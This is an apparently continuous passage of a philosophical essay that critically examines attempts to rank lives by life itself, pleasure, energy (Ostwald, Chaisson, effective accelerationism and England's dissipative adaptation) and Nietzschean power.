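Perhaps nobody could suffer that intensely, but the fixed version would still face the same problem. If suffering can be at most a thousand times as bad as an average minute of the unhappy life, it takes just under 27 days to reach the same −73. The fixed version implies that a baby who lived for 27 days in unbroken torment would have had a life worth living. It also implies, strangely, that the unhappy life is worth living if it lasts 73 years but not if it lasts 75.

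### A value that levels off

Lee's fourth section considers a compromise on which more life always adds value, but less and less of it, so that the total never exceeds a cap. He writes it as

value of life itself = *c* × length ÷ (length + *n*)

where *c* is the cap and *n* is the number of years that it takes to reach half of it. A very large *n* makes this behave like the linear version, and a very small *n* makes it behave like the fixed one.

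Suppose that 73 years of life are still worth 73 in themselves. If *n* is more than 7,300 years, the cap exceeds Paradise's score of 7,373, so a long enough empty life beats Paradise. If *n* is one minute, a person receives half the cap, about 36.5, in her first minute. A one-minute life could then be worth living even if it were about 19 million times as bad per minute as the unhappy life above.

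A defender will choose something in between. Lee sets *n* at 73 years, which makes the cap 146 in our example, and compares Eternity with three new lives. Bad Life is an unhappy life that is barely worth living. Good Life's contents are exactly as good as Bad Life's are bad. Short Hell lasts one year and is also barely worth living.

| Life | Length | Contents | Life itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
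| Eternity | no end | 0 | 146 | 146 |
| Good Life | 73 years | 72.9 | 73 | 145.9 |
| Bad Life | 73 years | −72.9 | 73 | 0.1 |
| Short Hell | 1 year | −1.87 | 1.97 | 0.1 |

Eternity narrowly beats Good Life, and an empty life of 110,000 years would be long enough to do the same. Short Hell counts as worth living, although its one year is nearly twice as bad as an average year of Bad Life. Lee adds a life of 100,000 years that is slightly less unhappy than Bad Life. At −0.9 a year, its contents total −90,000, and life itself can add at most 146, so it is not worth living, even though it is longer than Short Hell and less unhappy per year.

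These results are less damaging than the earlier ones. With the same figures, Paradise still scores 7,373, far better than Eternity. Short Hell is about twice as bad as the years the defender has already accepted, but it is not a year of torment. The force of Lee's objection depends on how bad a life the defender meant to call worth living. As Lee reads them, Kriegel claims only that moderately bad lives are worth living, while Nagel claims this even of very bad ones. If Bad Life is only moderately bad, Short Hell is a fairly miserable year, and someone could accept that it is worth living. If Bad Life is very bad, Short Hell is dreadful, and Good Life is a very good life that still ranks below an endless empty life.

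The levelling off also needs an explanation. A woman of eighty is as conscious as she was at twenty, so if consciousness is what is good, it is unclear why her eightieth year should add less than her twentieth. Setting *n* at 73 fits the curve to the length of a human life, but the number comes from a life expectancy table, not from the claim that being alive is good. The capped version may avoid the worst of Lee's cases, but its defender has chosen the curve for that purpose.

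### Which premise to give up

One reply in Lee's fifth section is that the value of life itself depends on how varied a life is, not how long. Spencer's definition of life as a combination of varied changes would support this. Eternity has no variety and Swift Hell has very little, so neither is a counterexample to this view. Lee answers with Diverse Hell, a life of pain, hunger, anger, nausea and every other kind of bad experience, with nothing good in it. On this view, if each experience were mild enough, the variety would make this life worth living. The example also works against any other measure on which a wholly bad life can score highly, presumably including activity and intensity.

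One could answer the example by saying that life itself becomes more valuable as the goods in it increase. Life would then have no value in either Eternity or Diverse Hell. But Lee asks why we should credit the value to life rather than to the goods that determine its amount. He compares this reply to saying that belief is valuable in itself, but only when it amounts to knowledge. Someone who says that seems to value knowledge rather than belief. Similarly, someone who gives this reply ranks lives by a standard other than life and attributes the result to life.

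Other defenders might say that any good or bad in a life, however small, outweighs any amount of life itself. This gives the right answers about Eternity and Swift Hell, but a single pinprick would then outweigh the value of being alive, and no life with more bad than good could be worth living. If the defender exempts some minor goods and bads, Lee can rebuild his cases from those. Saying that life itself can't be compared with its contents has the same drawback, because the value of being alive then couldn't outweigh the widower's pain and so make his life worth living.

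Comparing averages does not help either. If a better life is one with more value per year, a life of one blissful minute is better than a full lifetime that is slightly less blissful. Lee also considers a mixed measure, which multiplies average value by a scaled length that levels off as a life gets longer. It handles his main cases, but it implies that adding good years can make a good life worse. Adding some merely pleasant years to a very long life of excellent ones barely increases its scaled length but lowers its average value.

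The second premise is the worst one for a defender to give up, because no theory is attractive enough to justify accepting that a minute of pure torment is worth living. Someone who thinks that life is the only good could reject the first premise and say that Eternity is better because it contains more life, which would at least be consistent. Other defenders should reject the third premise, adopt a capped version with a moderate *n*, and claim only that moderately bad lives are worth living. This position is defensible, but it claims much less than Nagel did.

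A better option is to keep the judgement about the widower and drop the theory. Nagel's original text attributes value to perception, desire, activity and thought. Eternity contains some perception but no desires and almost no activity, so a person who values these things has no reason to prefer it to Paradise. The widower still has all four. He follows the news, argues with the radio and remembers his wife. Lee likewise suggests that people who find a bad life worth living may have undercounted the goods in it. On this account, the widower's life is worth living because of what he does and thinks, and being alive makes that possible. Lee notes that this could still give people a right to life, even if life itself is neutral.

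### Haydn and the oyster

Spencer would not have had to prefer Eternity to Paradise, because someone who only sees grey does almost nothing. But an oyster does a little, so the same problem arises with a long enough oyster life.

Crisp (1997), in *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, asks the reader to imagine being a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, succeed in his own lifetime, travel, and be cheerful and popular. The oyster will have only a mild sensual pleasure, which Crisp compares to floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, the angel offers to let the oyster live for as long as the soul likes.

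Crisp's target is hedonism. If each of Haydn's 77 years contains 100 units of pleasure and each of the oyster's contains 0.01, the oyster matches Haydn's total after 770,000 years and then exceeds it. If we count acts instead, as Spencer does, and Haydn performs 10,000 a day to the oyster's 100, the oyster catches up after only 7,700 years.

The oyster case is harder to dismiss than Eternity. As Lee points out, nearly everyone accepts that pleasure is good, whereas the value of life itself is controversial. A hedonist therefore can't say the oyster's years are worth nothing. A theorist who values activity can't say so either, because the oyster is active.

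The usual reply is strict priority, on which no number of oyster years could make up for the loss of Haydn's life. *Value Superiority*, by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, quotes two philosophers who held views of this kind. Parfit compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He granted that each day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living but denied that any number of such days could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy. James Griffin thought it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years of life barely worth continuing.

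Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill can answer Crisp without giving higher pleasures strict priority, because the quality and quantity of pleasures trade off against each other, as they do with wine. But if quality had a fixed weight, a long enough oyster life would still match the better life in value, so the extra years would have to count for less and less, as they do in Lee's capped version.

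### From Haydn to the oyster by small steps

The main objection to strict priority is the one raised earlier about the series of working years between the midwife's and the copyist's. A similar series connects Haydn's years to the oyster's. At each step, he composes for a few minutes less each day, hears a little less well and forgets a little sooner. If enough of Haydn's years are better than any number of the oyster's, then at some step in the series, enough years of one kind must be better than any number of the next.

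To prove this, suppose there were no such break. Then, for any number of Haydn's years, some larger number of slightly duller years would be at least as good, some still larger number of the next kind would be at least as good as those, and so on down to the oyster. So for any number of Haydn's years, enough oyster years would be at least as good, which contradicts the assumption. The proof requires that we can compare any two collections of years and that "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next.

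But this break may be less drastic than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three kinds of object, worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further object of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before. Any number of the third kind is worth less than 4 in total (2 + 1 + ½ and so on), so one object of the first kind is better than any number of the third. But three of the second kind are worth 5.25, more than one of the first, and three of the third kind are worth 3.5, more than one of the second. So enough objects of the next kind are always better than a single object of the kind before. A milder break remains, because two objects of the second kind are worth 4.5, which is more than any number of the third.

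*Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, uses this result to show that the argument from small steps does not refute strict priority in general. That seems right, but the example works only because additional objects of the same kind add less and less value. If we assume full independence, as in the argument about poetry and push-pin, a single year of some kind must still be better than any number of years of the next kind.

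Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that whether to give up strict priority or accept such breaks depends on the subject. It is hard to believe that enough pleasures of one intensity are better than any number of slightly weaker ones. A break is easier to accept if lives contain several different goods, such as achievement. This helps a philosopher who believes in several goods more than one who measures everything by life, since a year at one step contains nearly as much life as a year at the next.

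A life-centred account could look for the break in some fact about living things. Metabolism, growth and reproduction will not do, because Haydn and the oyster have them all. Consciousness may begin at a definite point, and the difference between a zombie and a person does seem to matter, but Crisp's oyster feels pleasure, so it is already conscious. Memory looks more promising, since lack of memory is part of what put Protarchus off the oyster's life in the *Philebus*, but memory varies by degree. A man who can remember a tune for an hour is not much better off than one who remembers it for fifty-nine minutes.

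Still, there could be a point in the series where Haydn can no longer hold a melody in mind long enough to notice when it returns. A biologist could in principle find that point, and it would be a fact about a living thing. There is presumably another point where he can no longer digest milk. Both are changes in how his body works, but we would consider drawing the line only at the first, because we already think that following a melody is worth more than digesting milk.

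## Energy as the measure: Ostwald and effective accelerationism

Measuring energy seems to avoid Spencer's problem of counting acts. Nobody can say how many acts an oyster performs in a day, but scientists can measure the heat it gives off, and a joule is the same amount of energy in an oyster, a merchant or a steam engine. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, built a theory of culture on energy and extended it to happiness. According to Szabadváry's *Wilhelm Ostwald's Happiness Formula* (1965), Ostwald declared in 1907 that the laws of thermodynamics could solve every problem.

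Ostwald's ethics starts from the second law of thermodynamics. Energy never disappears, but it spreads out, and once it has spread evenly nobody can get any work from it. A lump of coal can drive an engine once, and afterwards its energy has only warmed the air slightly. Ostwald compared this loss to the sin against the Holy Ghost, the one sin that can never be forgiven. He came to think that all cultural activity is an attempt to put energy to human use before it dissipates, and he drew from this a "categorical imperative" not to waste energy but to use it.

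Ostwald measured success by efficiency, the share of raw energy that ends up in the form somebody wants. An oil lamp turns 2 per cent of its fuel's energy into light and a gas lamp with a mantle 10 per cent, so the gas lamp is an advance. By the same measure, peace is better than war because fighting wastes energy.

Efficiency is a ratio, so it can rank two people who use equal amounts of energy, but only after someone has said what the energy is for. The oil lamp is 2 per cent efficient because its owner wants light. If she lit it to warm her hands, nearly all the energy would be useful. If the copyist's purpose is to fill pages, she may well be more efficient than the midwife, who spends half the night waiting. But her efficiency is zero if she wants to leave something behind, because her employer burns the ledgers.

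### The happiness formula

Ostwald worked out his formula for happiness during a spell of depression, which he hoped to escape by finding the laws that govern happiness. He assumed that a stream of energy flows through every living thing and that conscious experience is proportional to it. Some of this energy goes into things a person wants to do, and some into things she does against her will. If we call these amounts E and W, the obvious proposal is that happiness depends on E − W. Ostwald found this disappointing, since people already try to do more of what they like without any help from science. He also remembered that overcoming difficulties had once made him happy. He inferred that activity is itself a source of happiness, so the total, E + W, had to come in as well. In *Theorie des Glücks* (1905) he therefore multiplied the two:

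G = (E + W)(E − W) = E² − W²

G is the degree of happiness. Szabadváry quotes a version with an additional factor, k, which converts energy into feeling.

Suppose two people each spend 12 units of energy in a day. One spends all 12 willingly and scores 12 × 12 = 144. The other spends 6 willingly and 6 unwillingly, and scores 12 × 0 = 0. A third who spends all 12 unwillingly scores −144. Ostwald used the formula to explain why happiness changes with age. A young man who spends 10 units willingly and 6 unwillingly scores 16 × 4 = 64, and so does an old woman who has only 8 units but spends them all willingly. So the young can be happy despite resistance because they are vigorous, but the old have to avoid resistance to be happy.

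The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann replied in *Entgegnung auf einen von Prof. Ostwald über das Glück gehaltenen Vortrag* (1905) that the formula was arbitrary and that Ostwald had given no reason for the squares. Ostwald did argue for multiplying E − W by E + W, on the grounds that pleasure ceases when either is zero. But neither E nor W can be negative, so if their sum is zero, both are zero and so is their difference. The simpler formula E − W therefore already meets his condition.

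Other formulas meet it too, and they rank people differently. Compare a man who spends 9 units willingly and 3 unwillingly with a woman who spends 8 willingly and none unwillingly. Ostwald's formula gives him 72 and her 64. If we instead multiply E − W by the square root of E + W, he gets about 20.8 and she gets about 22.6. Ostwald's observations about youth and age are too vague to show which formula is right. His formula also doesn't fit his memory of difficulties very well, because more W with the same E always lowers the score, so a difficulty can raise the score only by drawing out more willing effort.

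A better formula would not solve the main problem, which is that willingness is not a quantity of energy. Two porters of equal strength carry identical pianos up the same stairs, one gladly for a friend and the other resentfully for a bad employer. A physicist who measured their heat and breath might find no difference between them, yet Ostwald's formula puts them at opposite ends of the scale. The formula distinguishes them by whether they want to do what they are doing, and a theorist could rank them the same way without knowing any thermodynamics.

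Ostwald might reply that striving is as much a part of life as the flow of energy is. His theory would then be about the will, with energy as a measure of how strongly the will is engaged. It would also imply that a copyist who loves copying does as well as a midwife who loves her work. It wouldn't apply to an oak, which wants nothing, and we could use it to compare people only if we knew the value of k for each of them. If k is 1 for a placid man and 3 for an excitable one, the same day's work makes the second man three times as happy. But to find k, we would first have to measure happiness in another way.

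### Weber's table

The sociologist Max Weber reviewed Ostwald's book on the energetic foundations of culture in 1909, and the review later appeared in English as *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984). One example Weber gives is a cabinet maker who spends a great deal of energy on an artistically perfect table. Nobody can ever get that energy back. Burning the table would give no more heat than burning a lump of wood of the same size, because whatever makes it a work of art is useless as a source of energy.

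Weber drew further conclusions from Ostwald's view. The prize for painting should go to whoever paints fastest, and artistic progress should consist in cheaper methods of making paint. Hanging should be the preferred punishment because it takes less energy than building prisons and paying warders. If Ostwald rejected such conclusions, Weber argued, he had to admit that he was judging by something other than energy.

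One could answer that the table saves energy later, perhaps by refreshing the people who eat at it. The Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, to whom Ostwald dedicated the book, made this kind of argument about music, which he thought altered the body's chemistry so that it used its energy better. Solvay also proposed to calculate each person's worth to society by multiplying the energy he has available for work by a coefficient for its social usefulness. This is a weighted sum like those that combine quantity and quality of life, and Weber's criticism of it applies to all of them. Weber objected that the coefficients were value judgements, and that he and Solvay would choose quite different ones. He did not object that they were hard to measure, since economists also reason with quantities that nobody can measure exactly. If Goethe and Napoleon each had 100 units of energy available, one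 historian might score them 90 and 30 and another 30 and 90, and no facts about the two men's energy could settle the disagreement.

Ostwald's own ranking suggests that such coefficients reflect the background of the person who sets them. According to *Ostwald, Weber und die 'energetischen Grundlagen' der Kulturwissenschaft*, he held that science is the highest form of culture because it achieves its results with the least energy. This measure favoured his own work as a professor of chemistry, much as Spencer's had favoured the life of a prosperous Victorian.

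Weber thought energy was relevant to the study of society, and he recommended drawing up the physical and chemical balance sheets of economic development. Stewart argues in *Sociology, Culture and Energy* that Weber's dismissive review is the main reason sociologists have largely ignored Ostwald. If so, that is a pity, because Weber mostly ridiculed the step from those balance sheets to what people ought to do. Ostwald had written, for instance, that living things try to secure the longest possible life for their species. Weber asked why he should care about the species, and pointed out that no efficiency figure could make it his duty.

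### Watts per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed a more careful physical ranking. *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015) defines energy rate density as the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. Chaisson uses it as a measure of complexity. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which makes 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day runs on about 130 watts and weighs about 65 kilograms, which makes 2 watts per kilogram. The values below come from Chaisson's papers, including the review *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014).

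| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun today | 0.0002 |
| Plants | about 0.1 to 1 |
| Lizard | 0.3 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Mouse | 4 |
| Human brain | 15 to 20 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Machines, from early engines to cars, computers and jet aircraft | 10 to 3,000 |

With this ranking, we can compare stars, lizards and computers on one scale without asking what any of them wants. The order also looks roughly like how many people would rank these things by importance, at least as far down as the brain.

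The resemblance does not last if we read the table as an order of value. A mouse ranks above a person, and a jet engine far above a brain. An electric kettle that draws 2,000 watts and weighs 2 kilograms when full scores 1,000, about fifty times as much as an adult's brain. Infants' brains score several times higher than adults'. *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2011) reports that a star ten times as massive as the Sun reaches about 0.4 watts per kilogram late in its life, which puts it slightly above the lizard.

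The scale also gives odd results within a single life. In his review, Chaisson puts fishing at about 3 watts per kilogram, felling a tree at 8 and cycling at 20, and he takes this as a sign that cycling is the more complicated activity. But he also notes that blood flow in an idle brain is at most 10 per cent lower than in a busy one. A woman who stops daydreaming and proves a theorem therefore hardly moves up the scale, though she would move far up it by cycling. The midwife and the copyist use the same amount of energy, so they rank equally if they also weigh the same.

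The figure for society depends on what we count as part of society. The world's 7.3 billion people used about 19 trillion watts, or 2,600 watts each, and Chaisson divides this by the mass of their bodies alone. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles, just as he leaves out clothes when he calculates the figure for one person. But much of the energy flows through the buildings and vehicles. Adding one tonne of them per person would lower the result from 50 watts per kilogram to about 2.5, close to the figure for a single human body.

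None of this refutes Chaisson, who offers a general trend in complexity and expects exceptions. He states that his data show no purpose, plan or design. He also holds that every system has an optimal range of energy, and that too much destroys it, as does too little, so he can't mean that more is always better. But he occasionally writes as if the numbers measured worth. The review says that the brain's high energy use is evidence of the "worth Nature has invested" in it. The heart and the gut have similar figures, but he does not praise them in the same way.

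### From entropy to utility

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology, especially artificial intelligence, with as few restrictions as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Unlike Chaisson, he draws conclusions about what people should do.

The argument begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and gives off more of that energy. Verdon takes this to show that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In his view, replication does this, intelligence does it faster, and markets do it on the scale of a whole civilisation. E/acc therefore aims to follow the "will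 of the universe" towards greater and smarter civilisations that are better at finding free energy and "converting it to utility". Verdon says he has no particular allegiance to biological life. He expects intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars, and he compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of everything.

The measure in this argument changes from free energy turned into entropy to free energy turned into utility. Suppose one stack of firewood burns in an empty field and an equal stack heats a school through the winter. Both end up as the same amount of heat. If the aim were to turn free energy into entropy, the bonfire would be at least as good, and quicker. Verdon would surely rather heat the school, so he needs "utility" to explain the difference.

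The *Notes* come closest to defining utility when they describe capitalism as a way of using energy to maintain and grow civilisation. By this definition, heating the school counts as utility, provided that some of the pupils later help civilisation to grow. There is a fair case that this standard derives from thermodynamics, because self-maintenance and growth distinguish living things from bonfires. But it still measures only amount. Suppose that two civilisations use the same energy and grow at the same rate, but people in one are free and make music in the evenings, while people in the other live in fear of their supervisors. By this definition, both have produced equal utility. A reader who thinks the first civilisation is better is using "utility" as economists do, to mean welfare or the satisfaction of preferences, and that sense of the word does not come from thermodynamics.

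"Smarter" has the same ambiguity. Verdon describes intelligence as the ability to find patterns that help a living thing to get resources, maintain itself and reproduce. By that description, hearing that a melody has returned would count as intelligence only if it helped with one of these tasks, and a smarter civilisation is one likely to be larger later on.

Verdon also seems to value consciousness, since he writes of carrying its light to the stars. He tells readers not to worry that intelligent machines might lack consciousness, because conscious beings will have a competitive advantage. Spencer similarly assumed that more evolved lives would be more pleasant. The *Notes* give no evidence that consciousness brings this advantage, and it is easy to imagine that it doesn't. If unconscious machines grew faster, an accelerationist would have to welcome a universe full of them or admit that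 consciousness matters apart from growth. Welcoming them would be consistent, but I doubt that many people who join the movement would do so.

The movement values even variety as a means to growth. In Verdon's version of a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. Verdon infers that regulators should leave room for experiment. This may be good advice, but fitness here means success in persisting and multiplying, so variety is useful no matter what is multiplying.

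### What England's physics claims

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, works through England's derivation and finds no mistake in it. The theory concerns systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and that some outside force also drives, such as a dish of bacteria that someone keeps warm and shakes. It builds on a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999:

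probability of a process ÷ probability of its reverse = eˢ

Here s is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If s is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop releases so much entropy that nobody will ever see the cloth push it back to the cue.

England extends this to compare two states in which a system might end up. Which is more likely depends on four terms. A state is favoured if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the route to it is easier to reverse, if the system dissipates more work on the way there, and if the amount dissipated varies little from one route to another. A state reached with more dissipation can therefore still be the less likely one. Suppose it gains 5 from its dissipation but loses 8 on the other three terms. Its total is −3, and because these numbers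 are natural logarithms, it is about one-twentieth as likely as the other state.

The theory therefore favours dissipation only when everything else is equal, which it almost never is in living systems. In a thought experiment in the LessWrong post, a tree and its soil sit inside a barrier that lets through only radiation. Sunlight becomes heat whether it strikes a leaf or bare ground, so the tree barely changes the total dissipation. Mercury has no life, yet it absorbs and re-emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. To predict which planet will have life, we would have to study the planets' chemistry, as we would without the theory. The theory also does not apply to the universe as a whole, since no known outside force drives the universe.

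Dissipated energy is therefore a poor measure of life, whether or not life is good. If it is nearly the same for Mercury as for a planet with forests and cities, we can't use it to determine how much life there is, let alone which lives are better. Verdon needs a narrower measure, such as the energy that living things and their machines capture and use. But to calculate that, we first have to decide what counts as alive, and England's equation does not help with that.

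### Why follow a tendency?

Even if physics did favour ever greater civilisations, we would still need a reason to help. The LessWrong post remarks that nature also tended towards infant death, which people have done their best to defeat. Moore had made a similar complaint about Spencer. A reader's comment under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The LessWrong post adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If growth were inevitable in that way, nobody would have to promote it, and if people can prevent it, an accelerationist has to explain why they shouldn't.

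Verdon has a better argument, which doesn't assume that the universe has a will. A civilisation that tries to stay the same will eventually meet a change it cannot cope with, or a rival that has kept adapting. Most free energy also lies beyond the solar system, so life that stays here will sooner or later run short. Anyone who wants life and intelligence to last therefore has a reason to want them to grow. This argument starts from a wish that most people share and uses physics only to work out what the wish requires, so it doesn't derive a value from physics.

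This is a fairly strong argument for expanding eventually, but a weaker one for expanding quickly. The Sun will shine for billions of years, so a civilisation that takes an extra century to develop a dangerous technology safely loses very little of the energy it could ever use. There is more reason to hurry when facing a competitor, but selection determines only which competitor survives. That gives us no reason to favour the survivor, just as a patient has no reason to favour a tumour because it outgrows the healthy tissue around it.

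The argument also gives energy a smaller role than Verdon's talk of the universe suggests. Someone who wants intelligence to last needs energy in the way that a hospital needs electricity. The hospital must have enough to keep its patients alive, but we wouldn't judge which of two hospitals is better by how much electricity they use.

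## Nietzsche: power and the rank of lives

Power, as Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) understood it, is closer to what a living thing does with its energy than to the energy itself. Nietzsche rejected Spencer's view of life as adjustment to surroundings. In note 681 of *The Will to Power*, a selection from his notebooks, he describes life as a will to power that works from within and absorbs more and more of what lies outside it. A tree whose roots break up a pavement fits this description better than one that only survives the winter.

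Ranking lives was central to Nietzsche's project, and in note 592 he calls "the order of rank among kinds of Life" the first problem. In note 674 he gives the objective measure of value for this ranking as "increased and more organised power alone". He argues there that the animal functions matter a million times more than any beautiful state of the soul, because consciousness is only a tool of the body. He therefore thinks it insane vanity to judge existence by how pleasant it feels, as Spencer did. In note 55 he similarly claims that if life is will to power, nothing in life has value except the degree of power.

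Nietzsche distinguishes power in this sense from survival. In note 684 he argues against Darwin's followers that chance helps the weak as often as the strong, and that the higher specimens of humanity do not last. So he could agree with Moore that a lowly species might outlive us on a cooling earth, while still ranking us above it.

### Quantity, quality and the notebooks

Nietzsche saw that measuring value by an amount raises a question about quality, but he gives different answers in his notes. In note 563 he suggests that we can't help feeling differences of quantity as differences of quality. Musical pitch is an example. Middle C makes the air vibrate about 262 times a second and the D above it about 294 times, but nobody hears D as 12 per cent more than C. If value works like pitch, an artist and a clerk might differ only in how much power they have, even though we feel they differ in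 kind.

In note 564, however, Nietzsche calls the reduction of all qualities to quantities nonsense, and argues that even the desire for more comes from some quality in whoever has it. In note 565 he says that all our valuations belong to the realm of qualities, and so to a human point of view. He calls the expectation that they hold for everything one of "the hereditary madnesses of human pride".

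This is hard to combine with note 674. If all valuations belong to our point of view, the judgement that more organised power is better presumably does too. A defender could reply that our valuations respond to power whether we know it or not, as our sense of pitch responds to vibration. That might explain why people value what they do, but it would not show that they are right.

The books that Nietzsche finished are less explicit about measurement. In section 2 of *The Antichrist*, he defines the good as whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself, and the bad as whatever comes from weakness. He describes happiness as the feeling that power is growing and that resistance has been overcome. But the feeling of power does not always match the power a person has. A gambler on a winning streak feels powerful while he is losing control of his life, and a scientist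 may gain great power over a disease over years when she mostly feels frustrated.

In *The Twilight of the Idols* (1888), Nietzsche applies a biological standard to people. He says the worth of a person's selfishness depends on whether that person represents the ascending or the descending line of life. In his view, someone whose life is ascending has extraordinary worth, and others should take great care to give him the best conditions because humanity advances in him. Someone in decline has little worth and should take as little as possible from those who turned out well. Nietzsche calls him their parasite. Even if we accept this ranking, the conclusion about what each person should receive also requires the premise that a person's claim on others depends on his rank.

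Ascent and descent are directions of change, not measures of how strong someone is. A convalescent who walks a little further each day is ascending and a champion runner just past her peak is descending, but the runner is still much stronger. Two people gaining strength at the same rate would also rank equally, whatever they did with that strength.

Earlier in the same book, Nietzsche denies that anyone can estimate the value of life, because a living person is a party to the dispute. He can still rank lives without contradiction, just as we can rank swimmers by speed without deciding whether swimming is worthwhile. But if we can't say that life is good, showing that one person's life is more ascending than another's doesn't yet show that it is better.

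Most scholars rely more on Nietzsche's books than on his unpublished notes. He collapsed in January 1889 and never recovered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, his sister Elisabeth took control of his papers and published a selection of the notes under a title he had once planned to use. Her arrangement had little basis in his surviving plans and was also marred by her anti-Semitism, which had distressed him greatly. In the same encyclopedia's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Leiter points out that Nietzsche presents power as an objective criterion of value only in notes he never published. Leiter also cites the scholar Mazzino Montinari, who showed that by the spring of 1887 Nietzsche had discarded the collection's most famous note, in which he declared that the world is will to power and nothing besides.

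### From "life seeks power" to "more power is better"

The philosopher Richard Schacht takes the notes literally. On his reading, power is an objective standard because it comes from the character of life itself. He compares life to a vast game, "the only game in town", whose nature sets the standard for everything in it. Leiter replies that this metaphor cannot support the conclusion, since all living things also obey the laws of physics and nothing follows from that about what is good.

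Leiter then tries to build a better argument for Schacht, modelled on Mill's attempt to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake. In outline it runs:

1. Something can be good for a person only if she is able to want it.
2. The only thing people are able to want for its own sake is power.
3. Something is good for people.
4. Therefore power, and only power, is good for people.

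The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Many philosophers accept the first, though it is controversial. The second is far less plausible. A father who sits up with a sick child wants the child to get well, and only a very broad idea of power would count this as wanting power. Nietzsche also did not hold the second premise consistently. He writes in section 6 of *The Antichrist* that there is decline wherever the will to power is lacking, but nobody could lack that will if people could want nothing but power.

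Schacht's reading therefore faces a dilemma. If everything alive seeks power, then so does the hermit who starves himself to punish his body. Nietzsche accepts this, since he writes in note 675 that even people who say no to life are expressing the same will. The hermit's life is then as much a will to power as Napoleon's, and the most we can say is that Napoleon got more of what both men sought. If some living things do not seek power, then not all life is will to power, and calling those lives declining assumes that life ought to seek power.

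A defender can take the first option and add that it is better for a creature to have more of whatever it seeks, but this is not true of most aims. A thirsty man who has drunk three glasses of water is no better off with a fourth. Power may be different, because seeking power always means seeking more of it. But some hoarders always want more old newspapers, and their endless desire does not make the newspapers good.

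Even if the argument succeeded, it would concern only what is good for each person. It would not imply that Napoleon's life was better than his valet's, and it would give the valet no reason to help Napoleon, whose gain in power might well be a loss for the valet.

### Overcoming resistance

Bernard Reginster's account of power makes its connection with growth easier to understand. As Leiter reports, Reginster takes the will to power to be a will to overcome resistance. To want this, a person has to want something in particular, such as to climb a certain mountain, and also want the climb to be difficult. Once she reaches the top, she has nothing left to overcome, so she looks for a harder mountain.

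By this measure, the midwife's life ranks above the copyist's, because a difficult birth offers more resistance than a column of figures. But pointless difficulty also raises a life's rank. If the copyist injured her hand and kept working in pain, she would overcome more resistance, but few people would think this improved her life. Reginster could reply that only the resistance in worthwhile tasks counts, but he would then need something other than the amount of resistance to determine which tasks are worthwhile.

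In *Nietzsche's Meta-axiology*, Huddleston explains that Reginster attributes to Nietzsche a "normative subjectivism", on which something, including power, is valuable for me only if it has roots in my own motives. The midwife could use this standard to compare two of her own years, but not to judge whether those years were better than those of someone with quite different motives.

Paul Katsafanas starts from Reginster's account of power and tries to reach a standard that applies to everyone who acts. His theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that some standards come from the nature of an activity. In the usual example, a chess player aims at checkmate, so a move that throws away a won game is bad by a standard she accepted when she sat down to play. Katsafanas argues that all action aims at overcoming resistance. Anyone who acts has therefore already accepted a standard by which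 she does better if she overcomes more, and she can't escape it by giving up acting, as she could give up chess. Huddleston notes that value on this view depends on us but is not an illusion, because it arises from what we aim at whenever we act.

This does answer why more power should be better, since it appeals to something the agent is already committed to, not just to what living things tend to do. But it is doubtful that all action has this aim. A man who runs a hot bath after work is acting, but he doesn't want the taps to be hard to turn. If Katsafanas replies that the man is hardly acting, he seems to be reserving the word "action" for conduct he already rates highly. Even if all actions did share an aim, it might be a poor guide to which of them is best. Anyone who writes a letter tries to write intelligible sentences, but the most intelligible letter is not necessarily the best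 one.

Deriving the standard from action also creates a problem for anyone who wants life itself to be the standard. Such a standard does not apply to an oak, which does not act in the relevant sense, but it would apply to a machine that acted and was not alive. So even if Katsafanas is right, he has derived a ranking from agency, and only indirectly, if at all, from life.

### A ranking without objective standing

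Leiter doubts that Nietzsche claimed any objective standing for his ranking. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche wrote that nature has no value until somebody gives it some, and that justice is a matter of taste. Leiter's main argument is that Nietzsche explains moral beliefs by psychological and physical facts about the people who hold them. Since these facts are enough to explain the beliefs, we have no reason to suppose that there are also facts about value to which the beliefs respond. On this reading, Nietzsche's preference for Goethe over a contented shopkeeper is only a preference, and he writes so forcefully to win over readers capable of sharing it.

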